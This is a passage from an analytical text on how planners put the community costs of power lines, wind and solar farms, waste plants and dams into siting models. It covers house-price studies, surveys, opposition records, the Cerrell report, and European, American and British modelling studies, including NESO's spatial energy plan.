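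Comparing homes around the same project also misses any effect they all share. Wind developers pay local taxes, which can fund schools or reduce other people's tax bills. Hoen, Brunner and Schwegman (2025), in *Uplifting winds*, report that wind projects raise home values across the wider community. Brunner accepts that homes next to turbines still lose value during construction or earlier, according to UConn Today's *With Commercial Wind Comes Rising Community Home Values, UConn Researcher Finds*. A model that counts only the net effect on the town would therefore hide the loss to the nearest homes.

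### Turning a price into a weight

Gibbons and Tang convert their estimate into a cost per kilometre of line, which an optimizer can use. They put the loss at about £6,000 per household within 1.2 km of the pylons. About 400 households live that close to an average kilometre of line in England, so the total loss is around £2.5 million per kilometre. Burying the cable costs an extra £8 million to £20 million per kilometre. On these figures, burial is worth the money only where homes are at least three times as dense as average, and perhaps eight times.

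The calculation is less neutral if planners use local prices, because a 10% fall then counts four times as much for a £600,000 home as for a £150,000 one. Planners routed highways through poor districts in the same way, because land there was cheap, and the Roskill Commission's noise values had this flaw too. Guo and colleagues found that homes which later got a view of turbines were already about 1% cheaper than their neighbours, and they think developers may have favoured places with cheaper homes.

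Using one average loss per household everywhere removes this bias. An economist could object that the owner of the expensive home loses more money. If the company compensated everybody in full, the unequal figures would be the right ones to use, because they would be the company's actual costs. Without compensation, using them mostly gives wealthier people more protection.

Compensation usually reaches only some of the people affected. Harleman found that the utilities paid nothing to the owners of 63% of the properties the Texas lines affected, because the lines didn't cross those properties. The National Association of Realtors quotes his estimates of the loss, which are about $12,000 for a typical affected property and $223 million in total. Full compensation would therefore have equalled about 3% of the programme's $6.9 billion cost.

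Even a good price study leaves some people out. It doesn't count a tenant's lost sleep, because the tenant owns no property that could fall in value. Sale prices also depend on what buyers will pay, and the people most attached to a place tend not to sell. If a family would refuse £300,000 for a farm with a market value of £200,000, the model still counts the farm at £200,000. Gibbons and Tang add that their method can't value damage to a landscape where nobody lives, though visitors probably dislike pylons as much as residents do.

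### Asking people to choose

Surveys can include tenants and visitors, and can cover unbuilt designs. In a *choice experiment*, each respondent repeatedly picks one option from a set. The options differ in features such as whether towers are visible, whether the company buries the line and how much bills rise. Analysts then use the choices to estimate how much each feature mattered to respondents.

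Suppose the answers fit the formula

$$V=-0.6\,T-0.004\,B,$$

where $V$ is how attractive an option is, $T$ is 1 if towers are visible from the respondent's home and 0 if not, and $B$ is the increase in the yearly bill in pounds. In the usual model, the chance that someone picks the buried line over the overhead one is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_{\text{buried}}-V_{\text{overhead}})}}.$$

If burial adds £100 to the bill, 55% of respondents choose it, falling to 40% at £250. They split evenly at £150 (0.6 ÷ 0.004), which is the estimated willingness to pay to keep the towers out of sight. A planner can use that figure as a weight.

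*Households' willingness to pay for overhead-to-underground conversion of electricity distribution networks* used such a survey in established residential areas of Canberra, Australia, and found that households were willing to pay an average of at least A$6,838 to bury the lines. The figure would be a poor weight for the view of a 500-kilovolt tower in Georgia, because the Canberra lines were low-voltage lines in local streets, and burying them also makes the supply safer and more reliable.

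In South Korea, Shim, Choi and Kim (2024) studied high-voltage lines using *contingent valuation*, a simpler method that asks people directly what they would pay for a change. They grouped respondents with similar characteristics and compared how much each group would pay to have the lines buried. Comparing groups is useful because an overall average can combine a few people who care intensely with many who hardly care.

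The wording of the question also affects the answer. Asking what residents would pay to bury a line assumes that the company is entitled to build it overhead. People generally name larger sums when asked how much the company would have to pay them to accept the towers, which assumes that they are entitled to refuse. Income also limits what people can pay. In Canberra the benefits appeared highest in areas with richer and older households, so local survey values would steer lines towards poorer districts, much as local house prices do.

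The best-known weakness of surveys is that respondents don't have to pay. People often say they would pay more than they actually do, and someone who expects others to pay has a reason to exaggerate. In Midway, Utah, 70% of residents in a randomized survey preferred to bury a planned line at extra cost, according to the local radio station KPCW. This is good evidence that residents disliked the overhead plan, but much weaker evidence of how they would vote on a specific charge. The percentage alone also can't be used as a weight, because it doesn't show the charge at which residents would change their minds.

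General opinion polls are even further removed from siting decisions. Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America*, note that polls typically find over 80% support for expanding wind power, yet residents often fight particular projects. Pollsters ask the general public about wind power in general, and most of those people will never live beside a turbine, so the gap isn't necessarily hypocrisy.

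### Which communities fight wind farms

Stokes and colleagues collected almost 36,000 newspaper articles to find out how often people fight projects. Trained students searched these for lawsuits, attempts to pass restrictive laws, protests and letters to the editor aimed at stopping a project. They counted a project as opposed only if at least three articles described opposition to it.

| | United States | Canada |
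|---|---|---|
| Wind projects, 2000 to 2016 | 1,184 | 231 |
| Opposed, whole period | 17% | 18% |
| Opposed, 2000 to 2008 | 13% | 8% |
| Opposed, 2009 to 2016 | 19% | 21% |
| Opposed in the most resistant region | 31% (Northeast) | 37% (Ontario) |
| Median number of protesters, where reported | 23 | 34 |

In the United States, areas with opposed projects were on average 89% White and 6% Hispanic, compared with 81% and 13% for areas with unopposed projects. Income hardly differed between the two groups. In Canada, where nearly all the host areas were overwhelmingly White, opposition was more common in richer areas. Larger projects met more resistance in both countries, and American projects with some community ownership met less.

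When White or wealthy communities block wind farms, fossil-fuel plants run for longer, often near poorer people and people of colour. Stokes and colleagues call this "energy privilege". Inside Climate News' *Is Race a Major Factor Behind Opposition to Wind Farms?* questions how much of the opposition race explains. In a dispute over a solar project near Lima, Ohio, the most active people on both sides were affluent and White, and the opponents' main advantage was their close ties to Republican officials. This is only one case, and it concerns solar rather than wind, but it suggests that access to officials can matter more than the neighbours' race or wealth.

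The 17% figure is probably too low. The American data over-represented projects that were close to completion, so they missed many that opponents had stopped early. Another list contained 25 more opposed projects, of which developers had cancelled 24. The count also includes only protests that newspapers reported, which favours groups that know how to get coverage.

Newer evidence is patchier. Heatmap's *It's Too Easy to Block a Wind Farm in America* cites Stokes as saying that opposition reached nearly one in four projects in 2016. In March 2026, the trade site Energy Central reported that landowners in Texas and Pennsylvania were fighting new power lines and that five Midwestern states were asking the federal regulator to block a $22 billion package of such lines. Those reports show that disputes over power lines continue, but they don't measure how common the disputes are.

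Records of opposition don't measure harm. A protest by 23 people may reflect the worries of thousands of residents or only those of the protesters. American wind projects that faced opposition were, if anything, in less densely populated areas than those that didn't, while the clearest drops in house prices were in populous counties. If planners used opposition as a proxy for harm, they could protect people other than those who lose most.

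### The Cerrell report

In 1984 the consulting firm Cerrell Associates wrote a report for the California Waste Management Board on where plants that burn rubbish for energy would meet the least resistance. Developers had planned 43 such plants in the state, and public opposition was their biggest obstacle. The consultants sent questionnaires to the projects' proponents, interviewed people in the industry and reviewed studies of who opposes unpopular facilities. Energy Justice Network's *Targeting “Cerrell” Communities* reprints the report with a critical preface.

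The consultants wrote that all social groups tended to resent a nearby plant, but that middle- and upper-class people "possess better resources to effectuate their opposition". They therefore advised keeping middle- and upper-class neighbourhoods at least outside the one-mile and five-mile circles around a site. They also suggested rating feasible sites by how likely nearby residents were to resist. Older residents, people with a high-school education or less, and believers in free markets were the least likely to do so, and young or middle-aged, college-educated liberals were the most likely.

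This is close to an objective function that penalizes sites where neighbours are better able to object. The consultants also proposed weighting education, age and political outlook more heavily than occupation, party and community involvement.

The report warned that low income was not a reliable sign of acceptance and that distance from homes mattered most. Its survey found no evidence that rural communities were more willing hosts, and it recommended heavy industrial areas close to the source of the waste. It also advised developers to give citizens a say, including the power to reject sites. But it recommended that developers screen the sites for political viability first, so the public would see a shortlist that already favoured places where developers expected little opposition.

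It is unclear how much the report influenced siting. The preface calls it close to a "master plan" and says the three plants that developers eventually built were all in communities of colour. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an activist newsletter, said the report came to light only after a *Los Angeles Times* story about three years later, and suggested that developers were applying its ideas across the country. Neither source shows a developer using it to pick a site. The report discusses existing proposals in Long Beach and the City of Commerce, so it can't have been the original reason for those choices. The report is much better evidence of what minimizing opposition means in practice, because the consultants wrote down their reasoning.

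### What happens when an optimizer minimizes opposition

Suppose an agency can build a waste plant at either of two sites that are otherwise equally good. A lawsuit would cost the agency $20 million in delays.

| | Prosperous district | Poor district |
|---|---|---|
| Households within a mile | 300 | 900 |
| Harm, at $10,000 per household | $3 million | $9 million |
| Chance of a lawsuit | 60% | 10% |
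| Expected cost of delay | $12 million | $2 million |
| Harm plus expected delay | $15 million | $11 million |

An optimizer that minimizes opposition picks the poor district, where the plant does three times as much harm. Adding the harm to the objective function at its full value doesn't change the choice, because the difference in delay costs outweighs it. If free legal help raised the poor district's chance of suing to 60%, its total would rise to $21 million and the plant would go to the prosperous district, even though the harm it would do in each district hadn't changed.

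This result can occur without anyone intending it. A statistical model trained on past objections could learn much the same profile that the Cerrell consultants drew up, even if its designers removed race and income from the data, because education, age and home ownership carry some of the same information. If the plant then lowers property values and wealthier residents leave, the district will look like an even easier place for the next plant.

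Developers can fairly reply that delay costs money, and that delaying clean energy also exposes the public to extra pollution. An agency can still allow for delay once it has chosen a site. When it compares sites, it can assume the same chance of a lawsuit everywhere, so that residents' resources don't affect the result. The agency will sometimes choose a site where it gets sued and loses time, but it will avoid steering facilities towards people who can't afford a lawyer.

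### Which measures belong in the model

House prices are the best source of a weight for noise, views and similar effects where enough homes are sold. Planners should normally use one loss per household, count rented homes as well as owned ones, and include the years between announcement and operation. Price studies can also show roughly how far from a facility the weight should apply. They can't establish a hard constraint, because prices reflect what people will accept in a trade.

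Choice experiments can provide weights for losses that sale prices don't reflect, though planners should treat the amounts as uncertain and probably too high. They can also help identify constraints. If many respondents reject a route at every price offered, planners have reason to ask whether it should be off limits. But a sample of respondents can't consent or refuse on behalf of a town, so the constraint should come from a law, a vote or a veto like Eurajoki's.

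Planners should not use counts of lawsuits and protests to set weights or constraints in a siting model. The subject of a complaint is more useful than the number of objectors, because it can reveal a cost that the model omits. If residents of one suburb object to noise at night, planners should add night-time noise to the model for every site, including those where nobody has complained.

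## Modelling studies: how the best plan changes when community costs are added

Once planners have expressed a community cost as a number or a boundary, researchers can test how it changes the best plan. They find the lowest-cost plan, add a term to the model that protects people or landscapes, solve it again and compare the two plans. Because nothing else in the model changes, the added term must have caused any difference. No comparison of real projects isolates a cause this well, as the arguments over New York's fires showed.

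### What the comparison measures

Let $X$ be the set of plans a model allows, $S$ the set of plans that respect some protection, such as keeping wind turbines a kilometre from houses, and $C(x)$ the cost of plan $x$. The modelled price of the protection is

$$\Delta=\min_{x\in X\cap S}C(x)\;-\;\min_{x\in X}C(x).$$

This price can't be negative, because the second search covers only plans that were also available in the first. Studies of this kind therefore can't show that protection saves money overall, so their results aren't evidence that protection is wasteful. If a rule costs €100 million a year and spares residents €150 million of harm, only the €100 million appears in the results. The researchers did not ask residents afterwards whether they were better off.

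The price $\Delta$ can also misstate the true cost of protection. If residents would block a third of the turbines in the cheapest plan, nobody could build that plan for the modelled price, so the true cost is lower than $\Delta$. The true cost is higher if protection moves the harm to people the model doesn't count.

### Scenic land and wind turbines in Britain and Germany

Britain has unusually good data on scenery because visitors to a website scored about 212,000 photographs of the countryside from 1 to 10. McKenna, Weinand and colleagues, in *Scenicness assessment of onshore wind sites with geotagged photographs*, used the 1.5 million ratings to score nearly every square kilometre, then tested whether scenery already affected planning decisions. Authorities approved 756 of 1,324 wind farm applications between 2001 and 2017. After controlling for project size and several other features,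 each extra point of scenicness cut the odds of approval by 22%, lowering the probability by about six percentage points for a typical application. (The researchers also describe this as a 6% fall for a 1% rise in scenicness, which misreads their own estimate.) Scenery had no detectable effect on the outcomes of 1,558 solar farm applications.

Removing the most scenic tenth of the land reduced Britain's potential wind generation by about 18%. The marginal cost of wind power rose by 8% when grid connection costs were left out and by 26% when they were included. Several of the largest existing wind farms, including Whitelee in Scotland, stand on land that such a rule would have excluded.

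These figures describe how much wind power the land could hold, which is several times what Britain uses, so losing 18% of it needn't raise bills by much. Price, Mainzer and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of landscape visual impact on future highly renewable power systems*, put scenery ratings into a model that designs the whole British power system for 2050. The system cost up to 14.2% more when they assumed high public sensitivity to the sight of turbines than when they assumed low sensitivity. Price, Mainzer and colleagues (2020), in a conference abstract with the same title, attribute this partly to the fact that some of the most picturesque places in Britain are also the cheapest for wind power. Protecting Scotland and the south-west also leaves the turbines closer together, so they are more likely to be short of wind at the same time.

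In Germany, Weinand, McKenna and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the trilemma of cost-efficiency, landscape impact and regional equality*, chose sites for another 50 gigawatts of turbines from about 160,000 possible positions. Their scenery scores, from 1 to 9, came from a statistical model of 45,000 photograph ratings. They ran the search with different objectives:

| What the model minimizes | Cost, euro cents per kWh | Average scenicness | Average distance to the grid, km |
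|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4.7 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| Scenicness | 5.3 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Distance to the grid | 7.7 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Cost, with turbines spread evenly | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

Choosing the least scenic sites raised the cost by 13%, and about 60% of the sites were the same as in the cheapest plan. Germany's wind is strongest in the flat north, which people rate as less beautiful than the south, so the cheapest sites are mostly away from the best scenery.

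The conflict between cost and scenery is sharper in southern Germany than in the country as a whole. In Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg, the sites in the cheapest plan had an average scenicness of 8.7, because the model picked windy land near the Alps. In the plan that used the least scenic land, sites in those states averaged 2.9. A finding that protecting scenic land is cheap for Germany as a whole is therefore a poor guide to the cost in Bavaria.

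The German 13% and the British 14.2% measure different costs. The German figure is the rise in the cost of electricity from new turbines, before any spending on the grid or on backup for calm days. The British figure covers the whole power system, of which turbines are only one part, so it represents a much more expensive change. The German comparison also holds the turbines' total capacity constant, but not their output. The plan that uses the least scenic sites produces 136 terawatt-hours a year and the cheapest plan 148, so Germany would have to buy the missing 8% elsewhere.

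### What setback rules do to the supply of land

A setback is a minimum distance between a turbine and something else, usually a house, a road or a property line. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) counted 1,853 local wind ordinances in 2022, up from 286 in 2018, and setbacks were among the most common types. Anthony Lopez and colleagues at NREL estimated what would happen if such rules applied nationwide in *Impact of Siting Ordinances on Land Availability for Wind and Solar Development* (2023). Sergi (2025), one of the team, gave detailed results in a talk with the same title.

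| Setbacks across the country | Room for wind, terawatts | Room for solar, terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 147 |
| Existing rules, with the median setback elsewhere | 4 | 121 |
| Existing rules, with a setback stricter than 90% of those in force elsewhere | 2 | 91 |

Geometry explains much of the gap between wind and solar. The median wind ordinance requires turbines to be at least twice their height from buildings, so a 200-metre turbine must stand at least 400 metres away, and one isolated house rules out about 50 hectares. At the strict setting of five times the height, the same house rules out 314 hectares. The median solar setback from buildings is 61 metres, which rules out little more than one hectare. Scattered farmhouses can therefore rule out wind throughout a county while leaving most of it open to solar.

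Lopez and colleagues didn't design a power system with the remaining land, so their result shows a loss of siting options but not what that loss would cost. Two terawatts of wind is still more than the capacity of all the power plants in the United States today, though some of it would be on poor sites. They call the complete absence of setbacks impractical and undesirable, and use it as a baseline to show how far national energy models overstate the available land when they ignore local rules. Clear rules can help developers by removing uncertainty.

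For Europe, Price, Valenzuela-Venegas and colleagues (2026), in *The electricity system value of the local acceptance of onshore wind*, did take the further step from land to cost. They set three levels of tolerance for turbines' effects on people and three for their effects on nature, then designed a power system for 28 countries in 2050 under each of the nine combinations. Three of the nine show the pattern:

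| Tolerance of both kinds of effect | Distance from settlements | Room for new onshore wind | Extra system cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 metres | About 5,000 gigawatts | Baseline |
| Medium | National rules | About half as much | 3.5%, or €24 billion a year |
| Low | 3 kilometres | About 200 gigawatts | 14%, or €91 billion a year |

Losing half the land adds little cost because the model leaves most of it unused. With high tolerance, it builds 1,446 gigawatts on land that could hold 5,000. Low tolerance leaves room for less capacity than the model would otherwise build, and it also bans turbines from forests, peatland, scenic areas and the places with the most vulnerable birds and bats. Windy sites tend to be excluded first because many of them are in sensitive places.

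The extra cost is spread unevenly across countries. Germany's costs rise by at most 7% in any scenario, while Czechia's rise by almost 30% and Austria's by about 25%. The Netherlands pays less in some scenarios, which is possible because only the total for Europe has to rise.

The medium level is meant to represent current practice. If fewer than 15% of a country's existing wind farms overlap with a type of land, such as scenic areas, the researchers assume that future turbines must avoid that land. But developers may have avoided it because the people living there could afford lawyers. In that case, the model would count the land as unsuitable because its residents had successfully opposed wind farms, much as a siting model that minimizes opposition would. Price and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't consult communities and that their scenarios mostly leave out cultural differences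 in tolerance.

Low tolerance also shifts some of the harm to other projects, as about 450 gigawatts of offshore wind and 500 gigawatts of solar replace the lost turbines. The researchers left out most of the local effects of these replacements and say they may therefore have underestimated the cost.

### Large gains for small sacrifices

Other studies find that communities can gain a lot at little extra cost. Owusu-Obeng, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Utility-Scale Solar Siting for Local Economic Benefits and Regional Decarbonization*, added local income to a capacity-expansion model of six states around the Great Lakes. They estimated how much of the money spent on a solar farm would stay in each of 524 counties, subtracted lost crop income, and weighted the result in the objective function. Putting 80% of the weight on local benefits raised them from $8.7 billion to $9.7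 billion by 2040 and increased the system's cost by less than 0.5%.

The gain went to some places at the expense of others. Michigan lost 39% of its new solar capacity and $100 million in benefits, while Ohio gained 75% more capacity. Counties with larger economies keep more of the money because they have local builders and suppliers, so the model moved solar farms there from counties with smaller economies. This is nearly the opposite of what someone would want if they took "community benefit" to mean help for struggling rural counties.

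Ohio also did well because its solar farms make large payments to local government. Most of the model's costs come from national estimates, so it probably counts these payments as a gain to the county without fully charging them to the developer. If so, part of Ohio's apparent advantage is only a transfer of money from developers to local government. The researchers also had to hold the total amount of solar fixed, because a model that maximized only local benefits would otherwise have built an infinite number of solar farms.

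Saha, Mistry and Majumdar (2026), in *An ArcGIS Framework for Mapping Human-Centered Noise Annoyance for AAM Infrastructure Planning*, looked for a route for electric aircraft carrying medical supplies between three heliports in Arkansas. They divided the area into a grid and charged the aircraft

$$c_{ij}=\alpha H_j^{\,2}+\beta d_{ij}+\gamma A_j$$

for moving from cell $i$ to cell $j$. Here $H_j$ is the estimated number of highly annoyed people in the new cell, on a scale from 0 to 1, $d_{ij}$ is the distance in miles, and $A_j$ is a penalty for restricted airspace. Squaring $H_j$ makes the route avoid the worst cells most strongly. The researchers then changed the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$:

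| What the route minimizes | Length, miles | Total annoyance score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 15.86 | 5.98 |
| Distance and annoyance | 16.05 | 3.22 |
| Annoyance and airspace penalty | 20.24 | 1.40 |
| Annoyance | 27.50 | 0.94 |

Making the route 1.2% longer cut the annoyance score by 46%. The first fifth of a mile of added length removed more annoyance than the next eleven miles. This happens when people live in clusters, because a small bend can avoid a cluster, but avoiding everyone requires a much longer route.

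The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests, and the 46% isn't a forecast of how many fewer people would be annoyed. Saha and colleagues calculated annoyance from each cell's distance to one hypothetical flight path, and they don't describe recalculating it for the new routes. A cell far from that path scores low because the model assumes no aircraft flies over it, but an aircraft on a new route through the cell would make noise there. The map does include where people live, so the advice to fly around crowded places is sound.

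Much larger models also have many alternatives that cost little more than the cheapest plan. In *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, Fabian Neumann and Tom Brown (2021) modelled a fully renewable European electricity system and looked for the smallest and largest possible amount of each technology at several limits on how far total cost could rise above the minimum. A limit of only 0.5% permitted a wide range of investments. Within 10%, Europe could do without onshore wind or without offshore wind, but not both, and it needed some hydrogen storage and a stronger grid.

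Residents who object to a wind programme therefore have good reason to ask which alternatives in the model would cost 1% more. The answer may not help a particular village, because these ranges are totals for whole countries and technologies. Planners also can't hold every technology to its minimum at once, because a system with very little onshore wind needs more of something else.

### Spreading the burden evenly

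Equality between regions turns out to be harder to buy than scenery. The German researchers measured it with

$$E=1-\frac{\sum_j\sum_k |x_j-x_k|}{2M^2\bar x},$$

where $x_j$ is the wind capacity per inhabitant in municipality $j$, $M$ is the number of municipalities and $\bar x$ is the average of $x_j$. $E$ is 100% if every municipality has the same capacity per inhabitant. Germany's existing turbines score 6.4%.

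Spreading the new turbines as evenly as possible raised the score to only 20.5%, partly because a rule based on population assigns the most turbines to big cities, which have almost nowhere to put them. It also raised the cost of the turbines' electricity by 49% and put them in more beautiful places.

This result depends largely on how the researchers defined an even spread. Measured across counties instead of 11,000 municipalities, the existing turbines score about 25% and the new plan could reach 43%. The result also depends on how much Germany builds. If it adds 145 gigawatts instead of 50, the even plan costs only 17% more than the cheapest one, because the cheapest plan must then use many poor sites too. Equal capacity also doesn't mean equal harm, since one town may have an empty ridge for its turbines and another only the field behind the school.

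Sasse and Trutnevyte (2020), in *Regional impacts of electricity system transition in Central Europe until 2035*, reached a similar conclusion in a study covering all the main ways of generating electricity. Their university in Geneva, UNIGE, reports that they modelled more than 100 scenarios for 650 regions in six countries and compared the three most extreme. The cheapest plan concentrated the effects in a few regions. The plan with the most equal costs spread the effects out but made them larger overall. Someone who cares about total harm could reasonably prefer the cheapest plan and compensate the most affected regions.

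In *A low-carbon electricity sector in Europe risks sustaining regional inequalities*, a later study covering most of the continent, Sasse and Trutnevyte (2023) compared 249 plans at or close to the lowest cost. They found that investment, jobs and cleaner air would benefit Europe as a whole, but the gains could be concentrated in the affluent north, while southern and south-eastern regions would be more vulnerable to the adverse effects. Most of the plans share this inequality, so choosing among them doesn't by itself correct it.

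*Historic drivers of onshore wind power siting and inevitable future trade-offs* compares 180 European scenarios for 2050. In these scenarios, the choice of turbine sites could lower costs by up to 43%, increase regional equality by up to 42%, or reduce the number of people affected by up to 93%. Each figure is the best result for one criterion, and no single plan achieves all three.

### Several harms at once: dams in the Amazon

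Reducing one harm can increase another that the model leaves out. In the Amazon basin, a dam's effects depend heavily on its location and on which other dams exist. Rafael Almeida and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing greenhouse gas emissions of Amazon hydropower with strategic dam planning*, estimated emissions from proposed dams, whose reservoirs release gases as flooded vegetation rots. The median was 39 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per megawatt-hour for upland dams and 133 for lowland ones. A planner who considered only emissions would therefore build in the uplands, but dams there can trap sediment from the Andes, which supply most of the sediment that feeds the floodplains downstream.

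Alexander Flecker and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing adverse impacts of Amazon hydropower expansion*, optimized five criteria together: river flow, the connections between rivers, sediment, fish diversity and greenhouse gases. For each level of electricity production, they looked for sets of dams on the Pareto frontier. With more than 350 proposed sites, there are over $10^{105}$ possible sets, far too many to check one by one. Because rivers join like the branches of a tree, the program can build partial plans for each tributary, discard those that another partial plan beats on every criterion, and combine the rest where the tributaries meet.

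Suppose three sets of dams would generate the same amount of electricity. On a scale where higher scores mean more harm, the upland set scores 1 for emissions and 9 for lost sediment, the lowland set scores 9 and 1, and a mixed set scores 3 and 3. A planner who minimizes only emissions will choose the upland set, and one who minimizes only lost sediment will choose the lowland set. Both will miss the mixed set, which has a total score of 6 rather than 10 if the two harms count equally.

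Flecker and colleagues concluded that uncoordinated, dam-by-dam building had already deprived the region of environmental benefits it could have kept. Avoiding more such losses would require the Amazon countries to plan together, since a country that plans alone has no reason to count sediment or fish lost across the border. Better weights inside one country's model wouldn't solve this problem, because it comes from who does the optimizing.

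All five criteria are environmental, and none measures how many people a reservoir would displace. Brill's objection to the Pareto frontier therefore applies here too, and the program may discard the set of dams that is best for riverside communities.

The German turbine study shows the same benefit of joint optimization on a smaller scale. When Weinand and colleagues minimized cost, scenicness and distance to the grid together, electricity cost 4% more than in the plan that minimized scenicness alone, and average scenicness rose from 3.6 to 3.8, but the average grid connection shortened from 5.4 kilometres to 3.1. People dislike power lines as well as turbines, so a plan that puts turbines out of sight at the end of long lines may do little to protect the landscape.

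### Why the prices differ

Much of the disagreement over the cost of restricting onshore wind comes from what each model can build instead. In *Cost optimal scenarios of a future highly renewable European electricity system* (2018), removing all onshore wind raised Europe's costs only slightly, because offshore wind in the North Sea and the Baltic replaced nearly all of it. *The Potential Role of a Hydrogen Network in Europe* (2022) reports that costs rise by 6%, or €46 billion a year, when planners can use only a quarter of the onshore potential. It also cites a rise of 9 to 12% from another model.

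Austria has no coast, so its main substitute for onshore wind is solar power. *The Cost of Undisturbed Landscapes* (2020) puts the cost of leaving out one 3.5-megawatt turbine at €995,000 or more over its lifetime. But wind's cost advantage disappears if the carbon price is low and Austria builds large solar farms on open land. If solar panels are restricted to roofs, leaving out turbines becomes expensive again, so the cost of protecting landscapes from turbines depends on whether the model also protects them from solar farms. For Britain, *Exploring trade-offs between landscape impact, land use and resource quality* (McKenna, 2021) estimates the potential of ground-mounted solar at 1,200 to 7,093 terawatt-hours, depending on the scenario, and that of rooftop solar at only 153.

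The estimated cost of strict protection also depends on the baseline, so campaigners on either side could quote an accurate figure that suits their argument. Strict protection raises European costs by 14% compared with a future in which people tolerate almost everything, but by about 10% compared with the medium scenario, which is closer to current practice.

The apparent cost of protecting communities also depends on whether a model uses weights or hard constraints. The solar and air-route studies used weights, so their models made only the changes that were worth their cost at those weights. The strict European scenario used hard constraints, so its model had to protect every listed place, including those that cost the most to protect. The low costs in the weighted studies therefore can't be extended to a rule that protects everyone.

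The cost of stricter siting rules is useful for a decision only when compared with an estimate of the harm they avoid. Going from medium to low tolerance in Europe costs another €67 billion a year, or roughly €290 for each of some 230 million households. If one household in twenty lived close enough to benefit, the protection would have to be worth about €5,800 a year to each of them to justify the cost. By comparison, a 10% loss on a €300,000 home is equivalent to about €1,500 a year at 5% interest. On these assumptions, the strictest rules would cost far more than the neighbours gain, and the case for them would have to rest mainly on the forests, peatland and birds they also protect.

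## Automated planners in use: Britain's energy plan, AI routing software and language models

The models that estimated the cost of protecting Europe's landscapes were research exercises, and no government had to act on them. In Great Britain, similar modelling is now part of official planning. In October 2024 the UK, Scottish and Welsh governments commissioned NESO, the operator responsible for Britain's power line principles, to produce a Strategic Spatial Energy Plan. According to NESO's *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan Methodology* (2025), the plan will set out what kinds of electricity and hydrogen plant the country needs, how much of each, and in which zones.

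The Strategic Spatial Energy Plan (SSEP), which covers 2030 to 2050, will influence where projects are built, though it won't pick sites. NESO's *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan (SSEP) FAQs* explain that a separate network plan, due in 2028, will use the SSEP's figures to decide where the grid needs new lines. The process for connecting projects to the grid will also follow the SSEP. New lines will then make it cheaper to build in the chosen zones, so the first SSEP will affect the results when NESO repeats the exercise three years later.

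### From a map to a limit in gigawatts

NESO uses a capacity-expansion model whose plans must also meet climate targets and reliability standards. Alongside it, a spatial evaluation groups the reasons for and against building in a place under four "pillars": environment, society, other uses of land and sea, and engineering. The two fit together in five steps, which NESO repeats as needed:

1. Analysts exclude land where physical, legal or land-use restrictions rule out a technology, along with leftover patches that are too small or awkwardly shaped.
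2. They convert the remaining land into gigawatts, because the cost model can't read areas on a map, and run the cost model.
3. They score the remaining land for each technology. Constraints, such as a valued landscape, count against a place, and opportunities, such as strong wind or a nearby grid connection, count in its favour.
4. They set a threshold and drop the land that scores worse.
5. They convert what is left into gigawatts and run the cost model again, changing the threshold to see how the cost responds.

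In simplified form, the last two steps add this condition to the cost model:

$$G_{k,z}\le \rho_k\sum_{h\in z} a_{h,k}\,I(s_{h,k}\le\tau_k).$$

Here $G_{k,z}$ is the capacity of technology $k$ in zone $z$, and $\rho_k$ is how many gigawatts fit on a square kilometre. Each small cell $h$ of the map has an area $a_{h,k}$ left after exclusions and a score $s_{h,k}$, where higher is worse. $I$ is 1 if the score is within the threshold $\tau_k$ and 0 otherwise.

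The optimizer therefore accounts for harm to a community only as a limit on capacity. Scores above the threshold act as a hard constraint, but those below it have no weight in the search for the cheapest plan, so a hillside that barely passes is penalized no more than an empty field. The lower scores can still affect which plan goes forward, because NESO later compares whole plans on their spatial impact.

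Suppose a zone has room for 6 gigawatts of wind under a strict threshold and 9 under a loose one, and the cheapest plan would build 8. The strict threshold moves 2 gigawatts elsewhere, and protection costs whatever that move adds to the plan. But if the cheapest plan would build only 5 gigawatts in the zone, the cost is the same under both thresholds. Protection then appears to cost nothing, although the model doesn't specify whether the turbines go on the hillside or the field.

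NESO's *SSEP Transparency Update* (2025, revised August 2026) describes 17 land zones for the cost model, with boundaries that follow bottlenecks in the grid. NESO will publish the results for 19 land zones that fit local planning areas better, and for 19 zones at sea. The 17 zones are large, averaging roughly 13,000 square kilometres, so even if a zone's total is modest, most of its turbines could end up in one valley. Developers and planning authorities will decide where the turbines go after the zone's total is already in the national plan.

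### One view, step by step

The societal pillar has four groups of indicators: recreation and tourism, employment, health and wellbeing, and community and visual amenity. The view from a popular hillside, for example, can count only if there is suitable data on it. NESO's *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan Methodology appendices* (2025) set five tests for a dataset: national coverage, strategic scale, quality, relevance, and equivalent data for England, Scotland and Wales. NESO leaves a dataset that clearly fails any of these tests out of the scoring, but may still show it as a background layer.

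These tests treat places more consistently, but they favour harms that a national body has already mapped. If only three councils have surveyed residents' favourite views, the score may omit those surveys. The tests also exclude small features mapped as single points if they need little or no buffer, because a project can avoid them locally. That is sensible for one small feature, but many small obstacles can together close much of a county to wind turbines, as the American setback studies found with isolated houses.

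If the view passes, analysts score its importance and how much each technology would affect it. Suppose they use scales from 1 to 3 and multiply the two. A hillside of importance 3 scores 9 for wind turbines, which would dominate it, and 3 for a solar farm that few people would see. Other constraints add 4 points for turbines, for a total of 13. The analysts then subtract 6 points for two opportunities, strong wind and a nearby substation, which leaves an overall score of 7.

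With a threshold of 8, the hillside stays open to turbines if NESO applies the threshold to the overall score, but is closed if NESO applies it to constraints alone. The 2025 methodology allowed for either. The choice matters in Britain because, as the scenery studies found, some of its most picturesque places are also the cheapest for wind power. If opportunities can offset constraints, a hill's view gets less protection when its wind is attractive to developers.

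Analysts may also multiply the scores of a whole category if they think the scoring has introduced a bias. That could prevent a category with many indicators from outweighing one with few. The multiplier is also a weight, so anyone checking the result needs to know which categories NESO adjusted and by how much.

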